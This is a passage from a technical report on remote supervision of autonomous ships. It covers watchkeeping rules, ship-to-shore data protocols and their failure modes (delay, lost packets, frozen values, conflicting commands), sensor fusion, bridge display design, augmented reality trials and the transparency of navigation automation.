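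The IMO Code gives a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles as an example of a traffic limit. If the partners set that number at zero for an empty bridge, the crossing encounter would exceed the limit about five minutes before the encounter as described, when the target is 21 minutes from its closest point. The officer would then have a little under ten minutes to reach the bridge, understand the situation and begin a 30-degree turn that still keeps the ships half a mile apart. A loaded ore carrier of this size answers the helm slowly, so the real margin would be smaller. Waiting until the target is 4.6 miles away would halve the time available.

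The watchkeeping rules are harder to satisfy than the geometry. The watchkeeping convention requires the officer to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it. The Code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a place, but has no similar provision for a cabin or mess room. On a plain reading, a sleeping officer is also not "always able and prepared to take over". The partners could keep the officer awake and nearby, give the watch to a centre ashore while the bridge is empty, or ask the flag state to accept a different arrangement.

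ABS will compare the concept with current regulations and identify such gaps. Avikus will define what its navigation system must do, and the shipbuilder will work out the changes to the vessel. Polaris will derive the numbers from real crew operations, including human response times, according to MarineLink. If its officers need fifteen minutes instead of ten, a six-mile ring is too small for this encounter.

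## How data travels between ship, display and controls

Supervisors judge a ship by positions that its instruments measured some time earlier, and their orders take effect only when they reach the rudder or engine. Both the measurements and the orders pass through several computers and at least one network. Researchers often build this chain around a bridge simulator first, because a simulated collision does no damage.

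### A simulated bridge with three channels

In *Data Interface for an Interactable Ship Bridge towards Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Wu, Hatledal and colleagues (2024) describe a simulator that sends out own ship's navigation data as NMEA messages, short lines of text in a format named after the US National Marine Electronics Association. The messages travel over UDP, a basic network protocol, to a computer called the "Sim-PC". Displays and remote clients connect to the Sim-PC by websockets, which keep a two-way connection open. The Sim-PC can also write commands back to the simulator over Modbus TCP/IP, a protocol from industrial automation.

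For advice, software reads own ship's position from the NMEA stream and suggests a heading, such as 030°, and the officer turns the simulator's own wheel. For external control, a program outside the simulator gives the order itself through Modbus. For remote control, a person somewhere else watches the ship and sends orders over the same websocket connection. Those orders still need Modbus for the last step, from the Sim-PC to the simulator.

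Wu and colleagues present the interface as a way to run tests at every degree of autonomy. The channels make this plausible, since experimenters can keep the same simulated ship and change only who or what reads the data and writes the commands. Degree one uses an officer on the simulated bridge with an advice screen, degrees two and three use a remote client, and degree four uses a program that writes commands by itself. The claim covers only these connections, so experiments with the interface are needed to find out whether a supervisor at the remote client notices a bad turn in time.

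The master's thesis *Hardware Design for Simulation and Remote Control Centre* (2020), from the Norwegian university NTNU in Ålesund, describes previous work as based on remote monitoring. It adds a control system that sends commands from a simulated shore station, which is modelled on the needs of one vessel, the Gunnerus.

### One NMEA sentence, field by field

Rødseth (2024), in *Onboard Maritime ICT Architecture and Standards*, gives this example of what a satellite positioning receiver sends:

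`$GPGLL,5057.970,N,00146.110,E,142451,A*27`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `$` | A sentence starts here |
| `GP` | The sender is a GPS receiver |
| `GLL` | The message is a latitude and longitude |
| `5057.970,N` | 50 degrees 57.970 minutes north |
| `00146.110,E` | 1 degree 46.110 minutes east |
| `142451` | 14:24:51, universal time |
| `A` | The position is valid (`V` would mean it is not) |
| `*27` | Checksum |

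The position is just off the French coast near Calais. The last digit of the latitude represents less than two metres. The sentence gives no speed or heading, so a display has to combine it with other sentences.

To make the checksum, the sender combines the character codes between the dollar sign and the asterisk using a bitwise exclusive-or and writes the result as two hexadecimal digits. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the sentence if the results differ. This catches a single garbled character, but the result doesn't depend on the order of the characters. If faulty software swapped two digits and sent 5057.790, the checksum would still be 27 and the ship would appear 333 metres too far south.

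The original serial cable carries 4,800 bits a second, enough for about six sentences of the maximum 80 characters. Instruments therefore update slowly by computer standards, by default once a second.

Most NMEA sentences report data, but some carry commands. The Otter, a small uncrewed vessel described in *OtterROS* (2024), receives its control mode and settings through custom NMEA messages. A data stream is therefore only safe to treat as read-only if nothing that receives it acts on commands.

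### What each protocol guarantees

UDP sends each packet once and does not check whether it arrived. *User Datagram Protocol* (Postel, 1980) states that the protocol guarantees neither delivery nor protection against duplicates, and refers programs that need ordered, reliable delivery to TCP. TCP numbers the data, waits for acknowledgements and resends what went missing, but newer data has to wait until the missing piece arrives. UDP is often the better choice for positions, since a new one will replace a lost one in a second. Losing a command to turn matters much more, because it may be sent only once.

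In Modbus TCP/IP, a master, here the Sim-PC, sends a device a request to read or write a numbered register, and the device replies. Rødseth points out that Modbus transfers only 16-bit values and identifies them only by their index number. Both ends must therefore be set up in advance with the same meaning and units for each register. If the Sim-PC sends a heading of 030° as 300, in tenths of a degree, but the receiver reads it in hundredths, own ship turns to 003° even though the message arrived intact. In the crossing encounter, that small turn cuts the passing distance from 0.35 to 0.23 nautical miles, which is worse than not turning.

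A websocket is a two-way channel over a single TCP connection. *AutoDRIVE Simulator* (2022), the technical report on a driving simulator, cites event-driven responses and low overhead per message as reasons for choosing websockets. With a websocket, the Sim-PC can send a new position to the bridge display as soon as it has one, without waiting for a request.

| Protocol | What it sends | Is delivery guaranteed? | Can it command? |
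|---|---|---|---|
| NMEA over UDP | Text sentences, such as position or heading | No | Only if the receiver accepts command sentences |
| Modbus TCP/IP | Numbered 16-bit values | TCP resends lost data while the connection lasts, and the device replies | Yes, by writing to a register |
| Websocket | Any message, in both directions | TCP resends lost data while the connection lasts | Yes, if the program at the other end passes the order on |

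Communication protocols do not guarantee that the rudder moves. A Modbus reply, for example, shows that a device accepted a number, but the steering gear may still be jammed, so the ship has to measure the rudder angle and send it back as separate data.

### From the simulator to a ship's network

Ships already use something close to the first channel. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61162-450 standard, devices put the same text sentences into UDP packets and send them to a group of listeners on the ship's Ethernet. On a typical bridge network, any connected device can listen to the broadcast traffic and add its own messages, according to *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022). This makes it easy to add a display, but also easy for a faulty or hostile device to add a second, false position.

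IEC 61162-450 adds a tag in front of the sentence to identify its sender. In one of Rødseth's examples, the tag includes `s:AB0001`, a sender code of two letters and four digits. Two GPS receivers both send sentences that begin with GPGLL, but their sender codes differ. The tag doesn't prove who sent the sentence, because a dishonest sender could use a false code. Rødseth estimates that a programmer can implement the protocol in a few days, but calls the specification somewhat ambiguous and expects problems when equipment from different makers uses its more complex parts.

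The standard's third edition, which the Slovenian standards body SIST reissued as *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2024), goes beyond broadcasting, with rules for error logs and for detecting two devices with the same sender code. An annex covers how to send commands and responses reliably, with a regular "heartbeat" message. A ship could therefore carry some commands on its navigation network without Modbus.

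A companion standard, IEC 61162-460, covers networks that need more safety and security. Its third edition, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2024), includes requirements for access control, redundancy and network monitoring. The committee raised the network load that triggers an alert from 80 to 90%, citing field experience. It also raised the maximum default time before an unanswered warning becomes an alarm from 60 seconds to five minutes. In the crossing encounter, delaying a 30-degree turn by five minutes nearly halves the passing distance.

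The biggest difference from a simulator is the gateway between the navigation network and everything outside it. Rødseth describes two firewalls with a protected zone between them, containing a server from which outside users fetch data. A direct connection to a device on the navigation network must use an encrypted tunnel that authorised personnel can turn on and off with a manual switch. This suits a technician who connects for an hour of maintenance, but remote steering needs a continuous connection, and an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to operate the switch. The owner would have to leave the connection on from the start of the voyage or get approval for another arrangement.

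For reading data, the Sim-PC's standard equivalent is the ISO 19847 ship data server, which receives data from the ship's networks, stores it and makes it available to other programs. The Sim-PC's writing function is harder to transfer to a real ship because a simulator has one set of registers, whereas engines and steering gear come from different makers and have different interfaces. According to SINTEF's *Interfacing ship systems*, connecting to ship systems requires knowing each system's location, protocol, settings and data format.

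In *Open testbed vessel* (2025), Piotrowski, Steger and Hahn showed one way round this on two test boats of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The Josephine has a combustion engine and a hydraulic rudder, and the Sally has two electric thrusters that swivel. On each boat, a small computer called a zone controller translates between the local equipment and a central server. A remote operator ashore steered both boats in trials in the port of Emden and the nearby Jade Bight. The commands left the shore in one format, and the zone controllers converted them into electrical steering signals on the Josephine and messages for the thruster network on the Sally. All the trials met the team's criteria, which covered whether data and commands arrived correctly and the engines responded, but not how well the operators understood the traffic.

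### Opening up the simulator

Researchers who want to try a new display or sensor on a commercial bridge simulator often can't access enough of its internals. In *LiDAR Co-Simulation for Maritime Assistance System V&V* (2026), Bathmann and Hahn complained that commercial products offer realistic ships and bridges but lack open, modular interfaces, and that their sensor models are black boxes. Users can exchange every part of a research simulator, but these simulators seldom connect to a real bridge in real time.

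The complaint is stronger for sensors than for steering. Kongsberg's *K Sim Navigation desktop console product sheet* (2025) describes a "Remote" mode in which an external chart display or autopilot steers the simulated ship by an NMEA message. The simulator Bridge Command goes further and publishes its own protocol. Its *Network Documentation* describes the text strings that the program exchanges with a separate controller over UDP and shows how each string begins.

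Bathmann and Hahn connected a simulated sensor to a real ship. While the Sally passed through the Emden lock, her navigation data fed a simulation with two virtual laser scanners at the lock entrance. The simulation produced measurements five times a second, and an assistance display used them to show the boat's distance from both walls. The simulation kept pace with the moving vessel, but the trial couldn't show how accurate the distances were because the entrance had no real scanners for comparison.

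Simulated data can also be sent to a real ship. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (December 2025), Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel fed simulated ships into the Sally's collision avoidance system. The boat moved through real water towards a target that existed only as radar tracks and AIS reports, so a failed manoeuvre endangered nobody. This requires stricter timing than an ordinary simulator. The simulation has to run by a real-time clock and share a time source with the ship, and it should not stop once it has started, because the target will jump if the simulation jumps to catch up.

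*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a ship simulator built from separate modules for hull, machinery, rudder, wind and current. The modules exchange declared inputs and outputs through an open-source library. Because the rudder has its own module, an experimenter could make the steering gear slower without changing the rest of the ship.

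*A Unified Experimental Architecture for Informative Path Planning* (2026) describes software that runs the same planning algorithm in simulation and on small survey craft. Like Wu and colleagues' interface, it separates commands from data. Motion commands travel over MAVLink, a protocol for uncrewed vehicles. Positions and sensor readings travel over MQTT, a protocol in which senders publish to a central broker and other programs subscribe to what they need. A web page shows the supervisor each vehicle's position and next waypoint. Rødseth warns that a central broker can make such a system too fragile for some purposes, and a Sim-PC that every display and command depends on has the same weakness.

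### What delay does to the picture

At 12 knots, a ship covers 6.2 metres a second, so a position three seconds old is about 19 metres wrong. In the crossing encounter, the ships' relative speed is 17 knots, or 8.7 metres a second, so the target moves about 87 metres relative to own ship in ten seconds.

A late target position beside a current own-ship position makes the CPA look too large, as with the two-minute lag described earlier. If the lag is τ and both ships have speed *V*, the display puts the target a distance *V*τ too far east, and the calculated CPA in nautical miles is

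CPA shown = 0.35 + 0.71*V*τ

If the other ship's position is ten seconds late, the calculated distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) is 44 metres more than the true 650. If own ship's position is ten seconds late instead, the calculated CPA is 44 metres too small. If both are ten seconds late, the errors cancel, so the CPA is correct and only the time to CPA (TCPA) is wrong, by ten seconds. A display that waits for positions from the same moment can therefore give a more accurate passing distance than one that always uses the newest position for each ship.

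Delay also makes the ship respond later. A ten-second delay before a 30-degree turn reduces the passing distance by about 22 metres. Such a delay matters little on the open sea, but it matters a great deal in a lock with a few metres of water on either side, or when a person ashore steers by hand and sees each swing of the bow too late to correct it promptly.

Modern networks add little to this delay when they work. Piotrowski and colleagues measured average delays of under 30 milliseconds on board their test boats, and under 100 milliseconds when the data also crossed a mobile network to shore. Delays were similar at loads from 100 to 1,300 messages a second. A ship at 12 knots moves about 60 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. An NMEA instrument that updates once a second can add a delay of up to a second by itself. But the boats used 4G and 5G near the coast, and the team notes that satellite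 links could change the results.

### Lost packets, frozen values and wrong clocks

If one position message is lost, a display that updates once a second goes two seconds without an update, and the ship moves 12 metres. A supervisor would hardly notice. But radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, so the display can't rely on the next one arriving. Commands need more care because UDP can deliver the same message twice. "Steer 030°" is safer than "five degrees more to starboard", which would turn the ship ten degrees if it were repeated. TCP removes duplicates but can deliver a command late, so each command should also carry an expiry time after which the ship ignores it.

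Frozen values are more dangerous because they look normal. Suppose the program that handles targets hangs at the start of the crossing encounter, and the Sim-PC keeps sending the target's last position along with own ship's current one. New messages still arrive over the websocket every second, and own ship moves across the chart. After five minutes, the screen shows the target four miles away when it is 3.2 miles away, and a CPA of 1.06 nautical miles, three times the true figure. The encounter looks safer the longer the fault lasts.

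The display could detect a frozen own-ship position by comparing the time in the NMEA sentence with a clock, provided the Sim-PC passes that time on. Some NMEA sentences, such as the standard one for heading, carry no time. The first computer to receive them has to add it, because a time stamp added later in the chain would make old data look new.

Comparing times only works if the clocks agree. If the clock ashore is ten seconds behind the ship's, data that is 12 seconds old appears to be two seconds old. Piotrowski and colleagues synchronised all their computers with one time server before measuring delays. A remote centre can also check the difference itself. It sends a message at *t*₀ by its own clock, the ship receives it at *t*₁ and replies at *t*₂ by the ship's clock, and the reply arrives at *t*₃. If the message takes equally long each way, the ship's clock is ahead by

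((*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₃)) / 2

With times of 0, 10.2, 10.2 and 0.4 seconds, the estimated difference is ten seconds. The whole exchange took 0.4 seconds, so the estimate is off by at most 0.2 seconds, even if all the delay was in one direction.

### Two clients and one rudder

A Modbus register keeps the last value written to it. Suppose the officer on the bridge orders 030° to pass behind the target, and half a second later a remote client with an old plan writes 000°. Both receive a reply accepting the value. The ship stays on 000°, but the officer's screen may still show the turn as accepted. If the bridge program and the remote client both repeat their orders every second, the rudder swings back and forth.

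One remedy is to have the steering mode determine which input steers the ship. In Kongsberg's simulator, the rudder lever works in rudder mode, and two on-screen buttons replace it in another mode. In autopilot mode the lever has no effect, and in remote mode an external system steers. This scheme is simple and easy to display. But a person who grabs the lever in autopilot mode gets no response, so the instrument has to show the current mode where that person is looking.

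A ship can also send every command through one program that accepts or rejects it. On the DLR's test boats, the central server can include a safety monitor that observes commands and can block them before they reach the engine. In one trial, engineers interrupted a commercial autonomous piloting system's control by rerouting data in the server.

Such a program also has to handle orders that arrive after control has changed. It can do this by numbering each period of control. For example, the shore centre might have control under number 7 when the link stalls and the bridge takes over under number 8. If the link then recovers and delivers an earlier order from the shore, the program rejects it because it is marked 7. People still have to agree on when control passes from one station to another, and the IMO Code's independent override has to bypass the program.

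### When the link drops

If a radio link fails without either computer closing the connection, a websocket can appear open until a timeout expires. Heartbeat messages let both sides detect the failure sooner. If each side sends one every second and treats three missing heartbeats as a failure, both detect it in about three seconds, during which own ship moves 19 metres.

The ship needs to detect a link failure as much as the supervisor does. Suppose a remote operator orders 20 degrees of starboard rudder, and the link drops before the order to bring it back. The ship's register still contains 20 degrees, so the ship keeps circling. A timer on board has to cancel orders that the operator no longer confirms and return the ship to a heading or start its fallback. A heading order is safer than a rudder order here, because the autopilot can finish the turn alone.

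Engineers can provoke these faults on a test bench. *A Cyber-HIL for Investigating Control Systems in Ship Cyber Physical Systems* (2023) describes one for a ship's electrical system, in which a central controller acts as Modbus master and communicates with the devices, its slaves, over an emulated network. According to the paper, any delay or interruption in the data can make the controller's outputs inaccurate. Researchers could use the same method in a bridge simulator with an interface like Wu and colleagues', delaying a target's position data during an encounter and recording whether anyone notices.

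### Age, source and link state

These failures determine what a display has to show about its data, starting with the data's age, counted from when it was measured, not when the message arrived. The maximum acceptable age depends on the ship's surroundings. If a supervisor can accept a position error *e* and the relevant speed is *v*, the data may be at most *e*/*v* old. The errors in the table are illustrative assumptions.

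| Situation | Relevant speed | Acceptable error | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing encounter | 17 knots | 100 metres | 11 seconds |
| Harbour approach | 6 knots | 20 metres | 6.5 seconds |
| Lock | 2 knots | 1 metre | 1 second |

In the lock, an instrument that updates once a second uses up the entire allowed delay before the network adds any. A single fixed limit would therefore be too loose in the lock or cause needless warnings at sea. The system also needs to track the age of each target's data separately, because a supervisor is most likely to miss a single frozen symbol among twenty live ones.

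Software can move an old symbol forward along its last known course and speed. This removes most of the error while the target keeps that course and speed, but it also makes outdated data look current. If the target slows from 12 knots to 6 just after its last report, the symbol is 185 metres too far ahead a minute later. The display therefore has to mark the position as an estimate and keep showing the age of the last reported position.

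The supervisor needs to know the source of each target as well as the age of its data. Radar tracks and AIS reports fail for different reasons, so the label should show whether a target comes from one or both. On a vessel like the Sally, the label also has to distinguish real targets from simulated ones, because the person responsible for the boat must be able to tell them apart during a test, even though the collision avoidance system should treat them alike.

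The display has to show the state of the link in each direction separately, because data can arrive from the ship while commands fail to reach it. It also has to show the time of the last heartbeat and which station has control. For each order, it has to show what the supervisor sent, whether the ship accepted it and how the rudder responded. If the ship has accepted a heading of 030° but the rudder is still amidships ten seconds later, the fault is on board, and sending the order again won't help.

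## Showing the ship and its surroundings

Most supervisors monitor the ship and its surroundings on four displays: the chart, the radar, camera video and a dashboard. AIS reports appear as small triangles on the chart or the radar. Software often draws a box around each object it detects in the video. The dashboard shows heading, speed, rudder angle and engine power.

### From several sensors to one target

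In the crossing encounter, radar, AIS and a camera can all pick up the target. A display that drew each report separately would show three ships, so software merges the reports in a process called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues treat both sensor fusion and the screens as part of designing for transparency.

The software first adjusts the position reports to a common time, because vessels send them at different intervals. Large ships normally send AIS positions every two to ten seconds, but small craft with simpler Class B sets send them every 30 seconds, in which time a boat at 12 knots travels 185 metres. *Maritime Head-up Display (mHUD)* (Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that aligns reports by their time stamps and updates each position every half second, using the last known course and speed if no new report has arrived.

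The software then has to decide which reports belong to the same ship. If two sensors have typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, a simple rule accepts a match when the two positions are closer together than

3√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

At 4.6 nautical miles, a one-degree error in radar bearing shifts a target's plotted position about 150 metres sideways. If the typical AIS error is 30 metres, the limit for matching the radar and AIS positions is about 460 metres. A camera measures bearing but provides little information about distance, so its box around the target would match any other ship on 049° equally well.

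Finally, the software combines the matched positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, giving more weight to the more precise sensor:

*x* = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

With these errors, AIS gets 96% of the weight. The supervisor sees one symbol that seems to combine two sensors but is based almost entirely on AIS.

### When the sensors disagree

Suppose the target's satellite receiver is faulty and its AIS position is 450 metres too far south. The error is just small enough for the software to accept the match. The merged symbol then shows a CPA of 0.52 nautical miles instead of 0.35. If the company wants ships to pass at least half a mile apart, the supervisor has no apparent reason to act.

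A safer display would show a single symbol only when the sensors give nearly the same position for the other ship. When the positions differ more, it would draw both with a line between them, calculate a CPA for each and show the smaller one prominently. The supervisor could then check the camera or call the other ship.

Low confidence is harder to show, because software can be unsure about different things. A label such as "vessel, 60%" could mean that there may be nothing there, or that something is certainly there but may be a buoy. The display should therefore show confidence separately for whether an object exists, where it is and what it is. A dashed outline could mark an object that only one sensor has found, and "type unknown" is more useful than a weak guess. If a ship labelled "type unknown" is crossing from port, the supervisor has a reason to look for fishing gear, because own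 ship would have to keep clear of a vessel that is fishing.

Experienced pilots don't reliably find sensor errors on their own. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey by Westin and Lundberg of 69 Swedish pilots who used software to predict their ship's course. The pilots valued the tool but struggled to detect errors in its sensors, and they often had no formal training in it.

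A second source of information also doesn't help if nobody compares it with the first. Before the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker in 2018, her crew mistook the tanker's deck lights for fixed lights at an oil terminal. Petermann and colleagues note that both crews neglected their radar information.

### What a camera leaves out

Moving the bridge's instruments ashore doesn't make up for losing the ship's motion, its sounds and the view from the window. In a 2018 experiment by Man and others, participants monitored six cargo ships with ordinary charts, radar and camera pictures. According to Saghafian and colleagues, the unadapted tools reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and made participants more inclined to accept the automation's output. They also had difficulty verifying information.

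One substitute is wide video. In *Enhancing Maritime Navigation with Mixed Reality*, Ujkani, Hohnrath and colleagues (2024) tested it on a working Baltic ferry, in 42 test runs over three days with three experienced pilots and navigators. The participants tried a 27-inch touchscreen and a virtual reality headset, both showing a chart and live 360-degree video, as well as augmented reality glasses for the captain. For practical reasons, the "shore" station was also on the ferry and connected by wifi, so the trial didn't test a real link to land.

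The participants found the video too poor for operational use, the zoom disappointing and the picture inadequate at night. Low resolution may explain this. The video was 3,840 pixels wide, which is about 11 pixels per degree if they cover the full circle evenly. At that resolution, a target 200 metres long would be nine pixels wide at the start of the crossing encounter, and a ten-metre yacht two miles away would be less than two pixels wide.

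On average, the systems scored 68.33 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on which Ujkani and colleagues count 68 as good. Participants also rated their own awareness fairly high, but these ratings don't measure whether they had missed a ship. Some reported eye strain in the headset after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes.

Researchers at NTNU developed a workstation called Prometheus. Over seven design cycles, it grew from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports tests on the small ferry milliAmpere1 and substantial gains in awareness, but doesn't quantify those gains. Directional sound could let an operator looking to port hear that a horn is sounding to starboard, which video alone can't convey.

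### Augmented reality and a ring of lights

Augmented reality places information over the navigator's view, so they don't have to look down at a screen. The glasses in the ferry trial drew a ring around each ship that sent AIS data, and the wearer could open that ship's course, speed and CPA. But when several ships lay on the same bearing, the overlays overlapped and blocked the view. The participants considered radar and the chart more reliable and saw the glasses only as a supplement. The glasses also had problems in waves, because their motion sensor registered the ship's tilt while their camera images showed a bridge that wasn't moving.

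Alignment matters for any overlay. If the ship's heading sensor is two degrees off, a marker for the crossing target appears about 300 metres to one side, perhaps on another ship. Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues (2019) found that wearable displays improved track-keeping in a simulator, but staying on a planned track is a different task from finding traffic.

Petermann and colleagues hung an aluminium ring, two metres across, above the officer's chair instead of using glasses. The ring has two rows of small lights, one with a light every degree and the other every half degree. A light marks each object's bearing relative to the bow, in colours modelled on real navigation lights. In the crossing encounter, the target would appear at 49 degrees to starboard and show red, because own ship sees its port side. Ten minutes later the light would have moved only 12 centimetres around the ring. The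 first version didn't show distance, so a ship closing on a steady bearing looked much like one far away.

Twelve navigation students tested the ring in a bridge simulator with the radar off. The ship ran on autopilot while they looked for 13 ships, buoys and other objects. Each student spent three minutes in each of four conditions: with and without the ring, in good and in poor visibility.

| Condition | Average time to identify an object | Objects missed, all students together |
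|---|---|---|
| Good visibility, no ring | 87 seconds | 3 |
| Good visibility, ring | 62 seconds | 6 |
| Poor visibility, no ring | 86 seconds | 17 |
| Poor visibility, ring | 70 seconds | 9 |

The time savings weren't statistically significant. Petermann and colleagues describe the counts of missed objects as averages per participant, but they must be totals, because they add up to 35 and each student had only 13 objects to find. If each condition contained a quarter of the objects, the ring cut the share missed in poor visibility from 44% to 23%. In good visibility, the share missed rose from 8% to 15% with the ring, but that is only three extra misses among twelve people and could easily be chance.

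The students reported a slightly higher workload with the ring, although a stress measure based on heart rate was slightly lower. They gave the ring a usability score of 64. For remote centres, the designers propose mounting the lights along the top of a wall of video screens and supplying them from a separate data feed, so that the operator would still see the bearing of each known ship if the video froze.

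### Where navigators look

In 2022, Wu measured how navigators divide their attention between existing displays. Navigators wore eye-tracking glasses in a bridge simulator while they crossed a stream of ships, mostly coming from starboard. Each of the six pairs of sailings included one with the electronic chart fully available and one with it partly disabled.

| Total time looking at | Chart partly disabled | Chart fully available |
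|---|---|---|
| Outside scene | 278–311 seconds | 241–280 seconds |
| Electronic chart | 5–20 seconds | 99–126 seconds |
| Dashboard | 226–245 seconds | 197–255 seconds |

With the full chart, navigators also shifted their gaze more often, for example between the scene and the chart 5.5 times a minute instead of 3.5. Wu takes this as a sign of more active monitoring. But eye tracking only records where people look, and some of the extra time on the chart was time they would otherwise have spent looking outside. Small fishing boats often carry no AIS, and Wu points out that navigators then have to find them by eye. In a separate run in light traffic, the navigator never looked at the chart.

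A remote centre could use such measurements to detect when nobody has looked at a ship's video for ten minutes. Wu also trained software to recognise from an ordinary camera which display a navigator was facing. In heavy traffic, the software was right 93.5% of the time, while the glasses recorded eye movements only 69% of the time. These percentages measure different things, but the camera was the more practical instrument on that run.

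### Many makers on one bridge

Later field research shows that officers put a lot of effort into combining displays that don't work together. For *Human-Machine Interaction Challenges for Bridge Operations in Large Passenger Ships*, Man, Brorsson and Björndal (2023) interviewed and observed 13 officers on two Baltic ferries and interviewed four maritime experts ashore. One officer worked out figures on a calculator, wrote them on paper and typed them into another computer. On one system, the chart and radar picture kept jumping back to the ship when an officer dragged it to look elsewhere. The controls for the stabilising fins came from a different maker and were well away from the navigation equipment, so the crew put up a cardboard label to remind themselves to switch the fins off.

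Mallam (2019) cites more than 30 brands on a single bridge. Each may use its own colours, menus and abbreviations. An officer can learn them all but, under pressure, may still press the button that would have been correct on the neighbouring screen.

International rules already require clear and unambiguous information on the bridge. Danielsen and Petersen, in *Somebody Else's Problem*, asked seafarers, shipowners, manufacturers, insurers and regulators why bridges still fall short of this. The requirement sets a goal without saying how to reach it, which makes it hard for designers to meet and for surveyors to check. Up to 350 suppliers may contribute to a ship. An owner who buys a standard model has little say in the equipment, and the officers who will use it have no clear say in the purchase. Many of those interviewed recognised the shortcomings but expected someone else to fix them.

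### What S-Mode and OpenBridge standardise

S-Mode was originally meant to be a standard display that an officer could activate on any manufacturer's equipment. Manufacturers resisted, and their trade association, CIRM, argues in *S-MODE* that designing a complete interface by committee would harm innovation and ignore users' preferences. CIRM proposed permanently standardising certain features instead, and the IMO approved guidelines based on this proposal in 2019.

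The S Mode proposal covers standard and user settings; terms, abbreviations and icons; the grouping of related information; and access to essential functions (Doherty, 2018, *S Mode and the Bridge Displays of the Future*). An officer joining a new ship should therefore find the closest point of approach (CPA) under a familiar name, near the other data on the same target. Manufacturers can still arrange the rest of the screen differently.

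OpenBridge, led by the Oslo School of Architecture and Design, gives makers shared designs for how interfaces look and behave. Over 1,000 companies had registered to use its guidelines by December 2024, according to Maritime Reporter (2024). In April 2026 the project also released ready-made open-source code. Marine Link (2026) reports that the designs cover engine control rooms and remote centres as well as bridges, so that an operator can move between ship and shore without learning a new interface.

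According to the shipping magazine HANSA, OpenBridge gives software a modern baseline but doesn't guarantee good design, so consistent screens can still be bad ones. If two manufacturers use the same symbol for a merged target and both hide a disagreement between radar and AIS, the supervisor makes the same mistake on both systems.

The ARPA project's *An Extended Reality Test Platform for Ship Bridges* describes a general lack of design principles for overlays. A related project, OpenAR, is extending the OpenBridge guidance to video in remote centres and to information projected on bridge windows. Such guidance will have to specify which objects a display should mark.

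### The object without a box

Suppose the supervisor is watching video of the crossing encounter. A box surrounds the target at 049°, and the software proposes a turn to 030°. A yacht without AIS is drifting two miles away on that heading, and the software hasn't detected it. The box draws the supervisor's eye to the target, and the unmarked water at 030° looks as if it has been checked.

Whether marking does more good than harm depends on how much the software misses. Let *p* be the share of objects it marks, *a* the chance that the supervisor notices a marked object, and *u* the chance that the supervisor notices an unmarked one on the same screen. The supervisor then notices a share

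*pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*

Suppose that without marks the supervisor would notice 90% of objects. With marks, the supervisor notices 99% of the marked objects but only half of the others. If the software marks 95% of large ships, the supervisor notices about 97% of them, up from 90%. If it marks only 60% of yachts, the supervisor notices about 79% of them, down from 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a display could help the supervisor notice more objects overall while making small boats less safe.

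The evidence for this effect at sea is still indirect, and the ring test doesn't clearly support it. Students missed more objects in good visibility with the ring on, but the ring's data came from the simulator, which had every object's position, so they never faced an object that sensors had failed to find. The ring could also hide objects, because it showed only the nearer of two on the same bearing. A buoy at 049°, for example, could hide the crossing ship behind it. *A Field Study of Multi-User Augmented Reality to Facilitate Collaborative Ship Navigation* (van den Oever, Fjeld and colleagues) also names overreliance as a possible disadvantage of overlays, and better shared awareness as a possible benefit.

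A direct test would remove the marks from a few randomly chosen objects and compare how often people notice those objects when everything else is marked and when nothing is. Until someone runs this test, removing all marks would be a poor response, because people also miss many objects unaided. In poor visibility without the ring, the students missed 17 objects.

One remedy is to keep the unprocessed picture available by showing raw radar echoes beneath the target symbols and providing a button that clears the boxes from the video. The supervisor can then search the water before seeing what the software found. Several students wanted such a switch for the ring. Some worried that they would forget to turn it back on, but a timer could restore the marks.

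The display can also show where the software is unlikely to detect objects. If the software needs an object to be ten pixels wide, it can't detect a ten-metre yacht more than about 600 metres away with the camera from the ferry trial. Own ship covers that distance in just over a minute and a half. The display could draw a circle on the chart at that range so the supervisor knows that yachts may be present further out even if no boxes appear there.

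A second person can also help. *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System* reports a simulator test set in the Dover Strait, in which chief officers reacted significantly faster and performed better with a human lookout beside them. Ashore, the lookout would have to search the video without the boxes, because otherwise both people could overlook the same yacht. A lookout would also add a person to the control room, which companies often build to reduce crew.

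## Showing what the automation perceives and plans

A supervisor who spots a drifting yacht on the camera needs to know whether the autonomous navigation system has detected it and whether the system's next turn allows for it. A missing box around the yacht suggests that the system hasn't detected it, but the supervisor can only check the turn by seeing the system's plan. Human factors researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the system has perceived, how it judges the situation and what it plans to do.

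"Transparent" can also mean nearly the opposite, that the technology seems invisible. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that designers of remote controls often want this, so that the operator seems to handle the machine directly. They call this "seeing-through" and the supervisor's kind of transparency "seeing-into". A remote operations centre needs both, because its operators want to see the water when they have taken the helm and what the software is doing when they are supervising it.

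### From the navigator's task to four layers

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, worked out what a supervisor of collision avoidance needs to see. For the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators on the bridge and combined the results with the COLREGs. He used goal-directed task analysis, which identifies a person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs. In the crossing encounter, one decision is whether own ship must give way. To make it, an officer needs to know the target's bearing and heading and whether it is fishing. A supervisor needs to know the same facts and what the system has concluded from them.

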